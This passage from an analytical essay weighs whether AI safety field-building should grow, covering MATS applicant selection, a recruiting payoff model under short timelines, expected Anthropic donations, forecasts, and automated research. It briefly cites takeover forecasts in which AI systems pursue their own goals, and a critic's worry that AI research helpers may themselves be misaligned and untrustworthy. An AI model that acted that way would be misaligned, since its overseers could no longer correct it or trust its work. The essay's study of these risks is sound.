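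Rising scores on CodeSignal, the coding test MATS used, are weaker evidence than Kidd suggested. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the last three rounds in the table, in which a randomly chosen successful applicant outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70% to 78% of the time. But among the fellows, scores had almost no relation to mentors' overall ratings (correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). In summer 2025, fellows with higher scores tended to get lower marks for both knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission (a correlation of −0.33 for each).

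Selection can produce a negative correlation among fellows even if good coders in general care just as much as everyone else, because anyone who gets in with a poor coding score has probably impressed a mentor in another way, perhaps through knowledge or commitment. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the test had been letting in skilled people who didn't care. Kidd had told another critic, John Wentworth, that many applicants already got the maximum score, so the test also can't separate the best of them.

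### How well anyone can pick researchers

Kidd's plan to admit many people and filter them later depends on good filters, but filters are not very accurate even when nobody games them. MATS tried to predict mentors' ratings from fellows' applications and could explain only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three successive rounds. Applications probably predict more across the whole pool, since the weakest applicants never became fellows and so have no ratings. MATS advised using applications mainly to rule out the weakest applicants.

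Experienced people misjudge candidates too. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If a few people produce most of a field's value, as some critics of growth believe, a strict filter could easily reject one of them. That is a reason to admit more people, though doing so will also let in more weak candidates.

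MATS has started to test for the understanding that Habryka found lacking. Applicants for summer 2026 had to rank the risks from AI, and MATS compared their rankings with one it had prepared. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors listed 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth by score and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. An internal memo recommended filtering more strictly for commitment to safety. But a question like this is easy to game, because applicants can learn the expected order without believing it.

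MATS also gave about 400 applicants a test meant to measure research taste, the ability to choose promising problems. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that the results might slightly improve predictions of whom mentors would choose, but the effect was uncertain. Nobody could yet say whether the test predicted good research, because the fellows had only just started.

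A proper test of dilution would judge every round by the same standard. The same experts could read research plans from 2023 and 2026 without knowing the year, and score execution and choice of problem separately. Fellows from each round could take the same short test on AI risk, and researchers could compare what the fellows were doing three years later. No study of this kind appears to have been published in 2026.

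Thomas-Walters proposed a related study that would be cheap to run. She audited 17 training programmes and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who had not taken part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Her study would follow applicants who only just got in and those who only just missed out, and check after eighteen months who was working full time on AI safety. It is meant to measure whether programmes help people's careers, but it could also show how much a larger intake would lower quality. If both groups went on to do equally good research, a programme could probably have taken a few more people without lowering its standard.

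Kidd opposed a separate suggestion in the comments to choose among the best applicants by lottery for one round. He thought the field had only a few years before AI reached human level, and he did not want to risk wasting the best mentors' time on weaker fellows. Thomas-Walters answered that her study would use past decisions, so no mentor would have to accept anyone they hadn't chosen. Individual programmes are small, so she wanted several to combine their data.

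Someone who had worked with ML4Good, which runs training camps, saw another limitation. A camp might take 15 people, but the organisers run it mostly for the best three, whom they expect to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Comparing the fifteenth applicant with the sixteenth would reveal very little about those three.

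## Do short timelines make new recruits less valuable?

Kidd did not want to spend mentors' time on weaker fellows because he expected human-level AI within a few years. If AI is that close, recruiting may not be worthwhile at all, because new people need time to learn, and they contribute nothing if AI transforms the world before they finish.

### When recruiting pays off

A simple model, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how much depends on the time left. Suppose a researcher gives up one year of research to recruit, and brings in k people who would not otherwise have joined. Each of them trains for d years before doing useful work. If T years remain until transformative AI, the recruits together do this much work, or none if the figure is negative:

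Person-years of work = k × (T − 1 − d)

A researcher who spends a year recruiting gives up one person-year of work. Three recruits who then train for a year each contribute three person-years if AI is three years away and none if it is two years away.

| Years left | 3 recruits, 1 year of training | 3 recruits, 2 years of training | Half a recruit on average, 1 year of training |
|---|---|---|---|
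| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 24 | 21 | 4 |

Recruiting breaks even when T = 1 + d + 1/k, which is two years and four months in the first case, three years and four months in the second, and four years in the third.

The model assumes that recruits are as good as the recruiter, that AI systems don't overtake them, and that all of them find jobs. The last assumption is doubtful in a field that already turns away capable applicants. If a recruit only takes a place that somebody equally good would have filled, k is close to zero, and more time doesn't help.

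### How quickly recruits become useful

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (March 2026), Bergal argues that recruiting and training are still badly underrated. Her team at Coefficient Giving has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, mostly to AI-related programmes. She thinks many of the people whom research groups such as METR and Redwood are about to hire would do more good by starting or joining an organisation that brings others into the field. Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood, told her that anyone able to do this should strongly consider it, but that he didn't know how many of these people could.

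A reader asked whether short timelines were a reason to prefer direct work. Bergal replied that they counted somewhat against programmes for much younger people, such as high school students. But she had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most recruiting looked very good to her even if AI was coming very soon. Another reader thought some high school students could do useful work just as quickly.

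This was Bergal's impression from her work, and her team's survey results don't include a measure of the delay. In the careers her post describes, the length of the delay depends heavily on where one starts counting. Hobbhahn was given a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015 and began safety research seven years later. But he joined MATS in early 2023 and had founded Apollo by that September. Neel Nanda, now an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, came across effective altruism at 14 and joined a student group at Cambridge. After his degree he did three safety internships in a year, then took a job at Anthropic. He calls the first internship "kind of useless" in its direct effects. Max Nadeau had three weeks to learn the material before he helped teach Redwood's bootcamp, which led to an internship there. Bergal acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked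 these examples.

A book or a student group may take years to produce a researcher, while a fellowship can take months to prepare someone who is already interested. If timelines are short, recruiters should concentrate on people who are nearly ready.

The survey, however, mostly supports the slower routes. 25% of respondents named a university group among their four biggest influences, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and only 2% named MATS. The answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new and small, and Bergal warns against treating them as up to date. She also says the way her team found respondents may have skewed the results. The survey also can't show that a short fellowship would work as well without the student groups that supply its applicants. A field that closed those groups could draw on its backlog of interested people for two or three years, but it would then run short of recruits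 if AI timelines turned out to be ten years.

As a rough estimate, the team's $150 million budget would pay for 500 person-years of direct work at Hobbhahn's upper figure of $300,000 per person per year. The staff of AI safety organisations was growing by roughly 190 to 440 people a year. Suppose the grants caused all of that growth and each newcomer needed a year of training. If AI arrived three years after the spending began, the newcomers would do 190 to 440 person-years of work, less than the 500 from funding direct work. If it arrived after five years, they would do 570 to 1,320.

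This check leaves out recruits who went to universities and other places that McAleese didn't count. It also assumes that the money could have hired 500 more good researchers, which it couldn't if people were scarcer than money.

### Money from Anthropic's staff

Many people in the field expect such a shortage. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, jefftk (December 2025) pointed out that many Anthropic employees had an outlook close to effective altruism and might soon have a lot of money. At a valuation of $300 billion, their extra donations could run to billions of dollars. jefftk, who usually gives away half of each year's income, was considering drawing on savings to give before this money arrived.

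A reader of Bergal's post used this to argue that the field should start recruiting before the donations arrive. In the reader's view, when money is plentiful, the field will be short of good people and projects to spend it on. Recruiting produces both, but it takes time.

Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, earlier than the June 2027 median forecast on a prediction market. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting every share it may have to issue. At that valuation, the 5% it has set aside for charity is worth about $75 billion, compared with $50 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion.

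*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) explains when the donors can use their shares. The table values each share at $87.64, the closing price on 23 November.

| Source of donations | Approximate value | When the shares become available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts | $70 billion | Mostly by May 2027 |
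| Seven co-founders' pledges | $118 billion | Partly around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The co-founders can still change their minds about their pledges, which Anthropic's filing calls "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not settled the amounts or the recipients. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) quotes Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, as saying that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He thinks, though, that fear of AI and excitement about it should make these donors act faster.

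AI safety will have to compete with other causes for the money. Anthropic has already promised $200 million for work on how AI affects jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers at non-profits, and $50 million for charities in the Bay Area. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

The dates make this a weak argument for recruiting beginners now. If someone starts a year of recruiting in December 2026 and the recruits then train for a year, they will be ready in December 2028. By then, most employees will have been free to give for about a year and a half. If employees give as quickly as the optimists hope, they will mostly fund people who began training before the listing.

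It is also unclear what kinds of people the field will lack. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, May 2026) reported that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year from Good Ventures' money. It estimated that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and that this money would otherwise usually be held for another year. Scott Alexander objected that he could immediately name five organisations, including MATS and METR, that could use an extra $10 million well. The reply was that some groups were waiting for a review, some wanted money from other funders, and some could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard.

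Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether there was a shortage of grantmakers. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 staff and 50 grantmakers, or 28 staff for each grantmaker, and suggested that some grantmakers might do more good in direct work. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that much of the job was finding people to start new projects. If that is right, the field mainly lacks founders and people who can find them, and more ordinary applicants would not help much.

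Some grantmakers learn quickly. According to lukeprog, one team hired four people during or soon after their studies, and all four directed a great deal of money within 18 months. A reader noted that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The team also needs experienced managers before it can take on many more beginners. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend while transformative AI approaches, though 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. A deadline three years away would therefore limit what both donors and recruits can achieve.

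### How far apart the forecasts are

Paul Christiano gave some of the most alarming forecasts of late 2026. He used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He opened his lectures in Toronto that November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military.

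In an interview the following week, Christiano gave a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the chance of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, he put it near 50% if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*).

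A much larger group gave far later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming they do so before 2100. The median answer was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

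| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Near 50% within three years | AI companies take no proactive steps |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year | Nobody slows down |
| Ord | AI able to take over, and doubling the speed of scientific progress | Median of 2038 | None stated |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
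| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | Panel agrees that AGI exists | Median of 2047 | It happens before 2100 |

Part of the gap comes from the definitions. An AI system might be able to seize power while still worse than a good professional in a few occupations, and people might take years to agree that it met the test. But the 2050 median makes the gap look smaller than it is, because it assumes that the panel will agree before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance, so the overall chance by 2050 is roughly 40%, and the unconditional median would be later than 2050.

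But Christiano and the panel also disagree about how fast AI is improving. On one test, AI came close to the panel's year-end forecast before the survey had closed. METR measures the software tasks that AI can complete by how long they take a human expert. The median expert in the survey predicted that by the end of 2026 a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

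The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), a follow-up to the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, is closer to Christiano's view. It estimates that AI is advancing at 70 to 90% of the rapid pace in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, by mid-2027 an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone comes earlier than transformative AI, and the forecast assumes that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

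Forecasts also change faster than training programmes can. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks several public forecasters. Only one moved their forecast earlier during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. An organiser who needs two years to find and train people can't redesign the programme each time forecasts shift.

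### Planning without a date

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises people not to choose between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and most of them are very uncertain, so he thinks everyone else should be uncertain too. His own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. In August he told Robert Wiblin that his median was still 2038, but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months.

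Ord applies this to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving sooner, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He lists training promising students in AI safety as another slow project. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be their best option about half the time once they account for when AI might arrive. He wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but suspects that people in AI safety are betting on it rather than just insuring against it.

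Even people with short timelines may have reason to recruit. Ord quotes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but he gave a 24% chance that it would take until after January 2037. The next table applies his forecast to a researcher who starts recruiting in December 2026 and finds three people who train for a year each. The years left are rough midpoints, except in the last row, which uses the minimum.

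| When AI arrives | Probability | Years left | Recruits' person-years | Multiplied by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | 2 or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 4 | 6 | 2.1 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 8 | 18 | 2.3 |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 10 | 24 | 5.8 |

On average, the recruits do about ten person-years of work in return for the one given up to recruit them. More than half of this comes from the last row, which Kokotajlo considers fairly unlikely. If a year of recruiting produces only half a recruit, the average falls to 1.7 person-years.

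These averages give a year of work the same value whenever AI arrives. But Ord expects direct work to be worth more now than later, and thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Suppose a year of research is worth more than usual only if AI arrives before 2029. If a year of recruiting adds three people, research would have to be worth about 34 times as much as usual in that case for the researcher to keep doing it instead of recruiting. If recruiting adds half a person, research would have to be worth only 3.5 times as much. When Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues about a similar ratio in 2015, their median guess was ten, which would favour recruiting in the first case and research in the second. The number of people a year of recruiting really adds therefore matters at least as much as the forecast, and Bergal's survey did not measure it.

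*Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a rough research note from Forethought, which also published Ord's essay, compares fully automated AI research arriving in 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it arrives in 2027, there is little time to train anyone, and the field will probably be short of talent rather than money. The note therefore advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to plan, in most cases, for early arrival. It advises funders to plan for dates closer to 2035, because new organisations and newly trained researchers would have time to put large sums to use.

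The note also gives its two authors' estimates of how good the future would be if humanity avoided an AI takeover. Both thought it would be better if automated research arrived in 2035 than in 2027, one by 29% and the other by 54%, though they describe many of the numbers behind this as guesses. By their reasoning, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on the 2027 case only if they could reduce the risk by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in it. An experienced researcher might manage that, but an organiser who runs a course for first-year students almost certainly could not, since the students would still be at university in 2027.

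## Does automated research reduce the need for more people?

None of these estimates includes automated research, meaning research tasks that AI does with little or no human help. Such research could raise or lower the value of a recruit. A newcomer may have little to do if AI can do the same work, but may achieve far more than earlier recruits did if AI makes every researcher faster.

### Kidd's 9,000 researchers

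By March 2025, Kidd had tried to calculate how fast the field should grow. He assumed that aligning transformative AI would take as much work as the Apollo programme, which he estimated at 810,000 person-years (90,000 engineers and scientists for nine years).

He took a speed-up from Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, who seemed to think that near-term and plausibly safe AI systems could make AI research and development 30 times as fast. Kidd assumed that every safety researcher would work 30 times as fast too. He allowed three years for the work, based on a forecast by Tom Davidson, who models how quickly AI might take over human jobs. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 blog post about the model, describes this as the time between AI that can do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Together, these assumptions give:

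Researchers needed = 810,000 ÷ (30 × 3) = 9,000

That is about 15 times the 604 technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. At the 21% annual growth he estimated for technical work, the field would take 14 years to reach that number.

The table shows what happens with other speed-ups.

| Speed-up from AI | Researchers needed to finish in three years | Work done by each researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 270,000 | 3 person-years |
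| 3 times | 90,000 | 9 person-years |
| 30 times | 9,000 | 90 person-years |
| 450 times | 600 | 1,350 person-years |

Faster AI reduces the number of people the task needs, but it also increases how much each person contributes. With a thirtyfold speed-up, a field of 600 would still be 8,400 people short, and each person added before the three years begin would do 90 person-years of work instead of three. The existing staff could finish the task without more recruits only if the speed-up were about 450-fold.

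All this assumes that AI multiplies what people do. In Kidd's formula, people and AI are what economists call complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. If AI systems could do the research on their own, they would be substitutes for people. A newcomer working beside them would then add three person-years to a total of several hundred thousand, which would make little difference.

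### Objections to the calculation

Shlegeris liked the spirit of the exercise but found it "a bit too wacky to be that informative". He thought Greenblatt's and Davidson's predictions were inconsistent, though he did not explain why. One likely problem is that AI companies would get the same speed-up as safety researchers, so they would need less than three years to automate the remaining jobs. Another is that the speed-up would start low and rise. If researchers worked at twice their normal speed in the first year, five times in the second and 30 times in the third, each would do 37 person-years of work instead of 90, and the field would need about 22,000 people.

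Shlegeris also found it odd to treat the arrival of AI that can do every job as the deadline for solving alignment, and to use Apollo or the Manhattan Project to estimate the work required. He thought only about 2,500 scientists and engineers worked at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, and that most of the Manhattan Project's other workers were purifying nuclear material. If those 2,500 people worked for three years, Kidd's formula turns their 7,500 person-years into 83 researchers, far fewer than the field already has. Counting all 130,000 of the project's workers gives about 4,300. Nobody knows which of these projects alignment resembles, if any, so the formula can't provide a target for the field's size.

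Neither Shlegeris nor Greenblatt took this as a reason to stop recruiting when they gave their opinions for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in March 2026. Shlegeris thought the field was somewhat better off every year because of capacity-building done that year or the year before. Greenblatt called the work underrated and wanted researchers to spend more of their time on it.

Garrett Baker, another reader of Kidd's calculation, objected that it had no separate term for work that must be done in sequence, which adding people can't speed up. A formula that ignores this will always show that the field has too few people. Baker accepted that the field might need many more people anyway. But if serial work is the limit, he thought the field should give up a reasonable amount of growth to attract people who are better at that work, possibly mathematicians and physicists. Ord had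 raised the same problem in 2014, and Kidd had responded to it in 2023 by proposing more lines of research at once.

Whether AI solves Baker's problem depends on what a thirtyfold speed-up means. Suppose one team would need 30 years to complete a series of steps, each of which must be finished before the next can begin. If AI lets the team finish every step 30 times as fast, the series takes a year. If AI instead provides the equivalent of 29 more teams working at ordinary speed, the series still takes 30 years. Kidd's formula gives the same answer in both cases.

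Capabilities research may be easier to divide. Kidd suggested that if progress came to depend on designing architectures or finding the best training settings, automated researchers could run many small experiments in parallel and keep what worked. This works when a test score shows which version is better. Alignment researchers have no comparable score for whether a very advanced system would be safe, so AI could speed up their work less than the capabilities research they are trying to keep pace with.

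### How much of the work AI would have to do

To make a researcher 30 times as productive, AI has to cut the human time needed for the same output to a thirtieth, or about 3%. The next table shows the result if AI does a given share of the work, using no human time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. The last column applies Kidd's formula to that result.

| Share of work AI does | Speed-up | Researchers needed |
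|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 202,500 |
| 50% | 2 times | 135,000 |
| 90% | 10 times | 27,000 |
| 97% | 33 times | 8,100 |

METR's software test does not show which row is most accurate. The Mythos preview could usually finish tasks of about three hours, but much of a researcher's job takes longer than that or is hard to describe as a task. People also have to check the results. On the other hand, the table does not count experiments that researchers would never have tried without cheap agents.

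Some people in the industry expect AI to do nearly all of the research soon. In July, AI company employees signed a letter asking for ways to pace development. IFP, a think tank, counts more than 1,300 signatures and summarises the letter's first claim as saying that the companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. The letter itself was more cautious, saying that the companies believe they could be close. Being close would not be enough for a thirtyfold speed-up, because automating the last part of the work makes the most difference. Going from 90% to 97% automation would more than triple a researcher's productivity.

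Judgment may be part of the work that remains for people. If AI systems can't tell which of their own results to trust, an organisation needs people who can. But most beginners can't do this yet either, so slow progress in AI systems' judgment would be a better reason to keep experienced researchers than to recruit many new ones.

### Newcomers who never catch up

One commenter on Bergal's post argued that programmes should already be giving less priority to the early stages of recruitment, where people are furthest from being ready. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and guessed that perhaps half of the people who began serious work on AI safety over the next year would "forever lag behind frontier AI systems" in research ability.

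The commenter gave no evidence for the figure of a half. By the same forecast, AI would overtake the other half too, including the best researchers, in about two years. Someone who spent one of those years training would have about a year left to do research that AI could not.

Someone who is worse than AI at research can still be useful. Most research assistants are worse at research than the professor they work for, but they help because the professor has limited time. However, AI systems are much easier to copy than professors, so a research group that can run another hundred agents has less reason to give the task to a beginner.

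One reader rejected the premise that research ability was what mattered. This reader thought people in AI safety do very little of their good through research and most of it by helping others understand what is happening with AI, what is at stake and what might reduce the risk. The reader also saw a lot of value in building tools that could help countries, companies or politicians coordinate, but thought most current alignment work was useless and said the same of most work in any field.

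The commenter agreed that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but thought that people who can't contribute to research would still find it harder to advance, because mentors and collaborators would gain nothing from working with them. The reader was puzzled and asked whether such people would be unable to meet policymakers or write for the public. The reader added that if the commenter meant few of them would get jobs at AI companies, that was an advantage.

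The same reader also argued that capacity-building attracts very able people who will have been using AI to improve their own work, and that nobody needs five years of experience to contribute to research when a model can fill the gaps in their knowledge. The commenter agreed that five years was unnecessary, but expected that people would soon need some minimum understanding of AI safety, because without it they would only be managing a group of AI agents, which another agent could do.

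Bergal and the commenter had different newcomers in mind. A capable programmer who learns the field quickly with AI's help may be useful within months, as Bergal had often seen. A student who has just heard of AI safety and wants to become a researcher by 2029 is in a much worse position if the commenter is right about 2028. That student could still be a good investment if AI takes longer, or if they go into policy.

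If mentors stop taking beginners, fewer people may develop research judgment. Researchers have usually learned it by doing smaller tasks for someone who already had it, and AI is taking over those tasks. A group could save money by giving them all to agents and find a few years later that it had nobody ready to become a research lead. This would not matter if AI improved quickly enough to lead research too. But if AI's judgment improved more slowly than its programming, the field would be short of the people it needed to supervise AI.

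### Leaving work for AI to finish

People could also do useful research that they have no hope of finishing themselves. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay from April 2025, argues that people could direct AIs to pursue even a very incomplete line of research. Without it, they would have to rely more on the AIs' own judgment about what to study. The essay applies this mainly to decision theory and agent foundations, the study of what goals and reasoning are in any intelligent system. Interpretability and AI control are more likely to be useful soon in any case.

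One critic replied that short timelines still reduce the value of such work, probably by a factor of ten. The critic said that deep theory takes time away from studying current AI systems or improving policy, and that if the theory is wrong, giving it to AI researchers could entrench the mistake. The critic also wondered whether theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before. Another critic thought the argument failed at the start because the AI people hoped would help was itself misaligned and could not be trusted.

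A plan to hand research to AI needs people who can check the AI's work. James Lucassen discussed this with Kidd, who had hoped that early AI systems could help align later ones. Lucassen thought this wouldn't work if AI improved very suddenly. If it improved more slowly, he saw some value in having more human experts in agent foundations to oversee AI's work on the subject. How much they helped would depend on whether the remaining work needed new concepts or mostly a lot of labour with existing ones, and on how quickly people lost the ability to judge ideas more advanced than their own. He considered both questions very hard and was hesitant to rely on the plan.

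Kidd was not relying completely on automated research either. He gave $25,000 to PIBBSS, a programme that supports more speculative research, partly because some of that research might be critical if early AI systems did not help much with alignment.

Reflecting on his own career, Buck Shlegeris once imagined how a human expert might help late in AI's development. In his scenario, the head of alignment at an AI company is delighted to hire him because he has spent four years on a subject that has become extremely useful for aligning AI systems or safely getting work out of them. Without him, the company would take many more risks. This is a good reason for experienced people to stay in the field, but a weaker reason to recruit beginners, since someone who starts in December 2026 will not have four years' experience until the end of 2030.

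A reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* expected something similar across the industry. For a time, AI agents might be very good at doing research but bad at managing it, and companies would be eager to hire human experts to supervise large numbers of agents. People without recognised credentials or good relations with the companies would be less likely to get these jobs. The reader also suggested postponing projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering cheap. A safety group that followed this advice would delay hiring some engineers and never need to hire others.

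### Computing power or salaries

AI research assistants cost money too, so organisations have to choose between paying for more people and paying for more AI. The better choice depends on what AI costs and how much it speeds up each person's work.

Suppose a group has $9 million a year and pays $300,000 for each researcher, the top of Hobbhahn's range. It could employ 30 people without AI, or ten people who each use $600,000 of AI a year. The ten would get more done only if AI made them more than three times as productive. If AI did half of the work, each researcher would be only twice as productive, so the group should hire more people and buy less AI. If the price of AI fell by 90%, the group could afford 25 people with the same amount of AI each, and they would get more done than 30 people without AI if it made them more than 1.2 times as productive.

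No group has to make such an extreme choice, because the first few dollars spent on AI each day probably provide much of the benefit. But the calculation shows why cheaper AI does not simply replace staff, since a group can afford to equip more people when the price falls.

The limit might be access to computing power rather than money. A second reader of *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* expected AI companies to use much more of their computing power for their own research once they had automated it, leaving less to sell. Outsiders could then no longer compete, and safety researchers would have to persuade the companies' leaders to pursue their ideas. This reader also pointed out that finishing alignment research sooner would not help if dangerous AI arrived sooner still.

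A third reader disagreed, arguing that safety researchers needed only one leading company to keep selling access to its models, and that several had plenty of computing power. The reader thought it would make economic sense for companies to keep selling access, because developing models and using them took different skills. The reader also doubted that alignment research would be short of computing power, and advised people to learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to win over executives.

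Another participant described how public access could end anyway. Once models became extremely useful for cyberattacks, or could run a business without much skill from the user, an AI company might earn more by keeping them for itself or selling them only to large, vetted customers. Even a 90-day lead over competitors could be as big as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 if AI was improving much faster by then. The participant wanted a company friendly to the AI safety community to arrange early access for alignment researchers it trusted.

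The effect on recruitment depends on whether companies keep selling their best models. If they do, a new researcher at a small non-profit gets roughly the same speed-up as one at OpenAI. If they keep the models to themselves, much of the field will work at about its old speed, and the company safety jobs that Bengio wants people to leave will become more powerful.

Companies' decisions could then matter more than the number of safety researchers. In 80,000 Hours' *It's Crunch Time* (2026), Ajeya Cotra discussed a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. She wanted people to use the AI systems of that period to solve safety and other societal problems, not only to make AI more capable. If a company had the equivalent of a million researchers running on its computers, moving 1% of them to safety would add 10,000, more than the 9,000 people in Kidd's calculation. Outsiders would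 need to know that the period had begun before they could press for this, which is one reason Cotra was interested in transparency requirements and early warning systems.

### Training people for other jobs

Automation is already affecting which kinds of people organisers want. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd expected AI to replace or supplement more and more of the work of iterators, the experimenters MATS had become best at training. He thought connectors, who propose new ideas, might become much more common as AI agents made their theories easier to test.

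Kidd also described a third type, the amplifier, who helps other people's projects grow, for example by managing a research team. Growing organisations increasingly wanted amplifiers. In his interview for Into AI Safety, he called them an easy opportunity that most field-builders were missing. Habryka did not think the three types were real, or that they captured much of what mattered about people.

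AI is less likely to replace managers soon if it does research tasks well but judges research badly. But managers are useful only if they have something to manage. An organisation that replaces ten junior researchers with agents may need one person who can direct the agents and no conventional manager. The demand Kidd saw for managers, or "amplifiers", came from organisations that were still adding staff.

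In reply to concerns about recruiting people who were already doing good elsewhere, a commenter familiar with Kairos, which runs research programmes and supports student groups, said that much capacity-building had shifted towards policy researchers, operations staff, generalists, middle managers, recruiters and communications staff. The commenter added that two doctors with strong public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk. The commenter also said that Kairos had tried to word its application decisions so that people better suited to other work would consider that work, without discouraging those who might succeed on another attempt.

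The commenter on Bergal's post would cut back early recruitment, but Bergal still wanted more of it, including retreats where promising university students could meet people working in AI safety. Most of her other suggested projects were for different audiences. They included workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics, programmes for mid-career professionals, and videos or writing that might reach people who had never thought about AI risk.

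Kidd expected MATS mentors to care more about strategic knowledge again as AI took over more of the experiments. If he is right, MATS will have to look harder for the understanding Habryka found missing, because AI will be able to supply more of the skill MATS had been selecting for.
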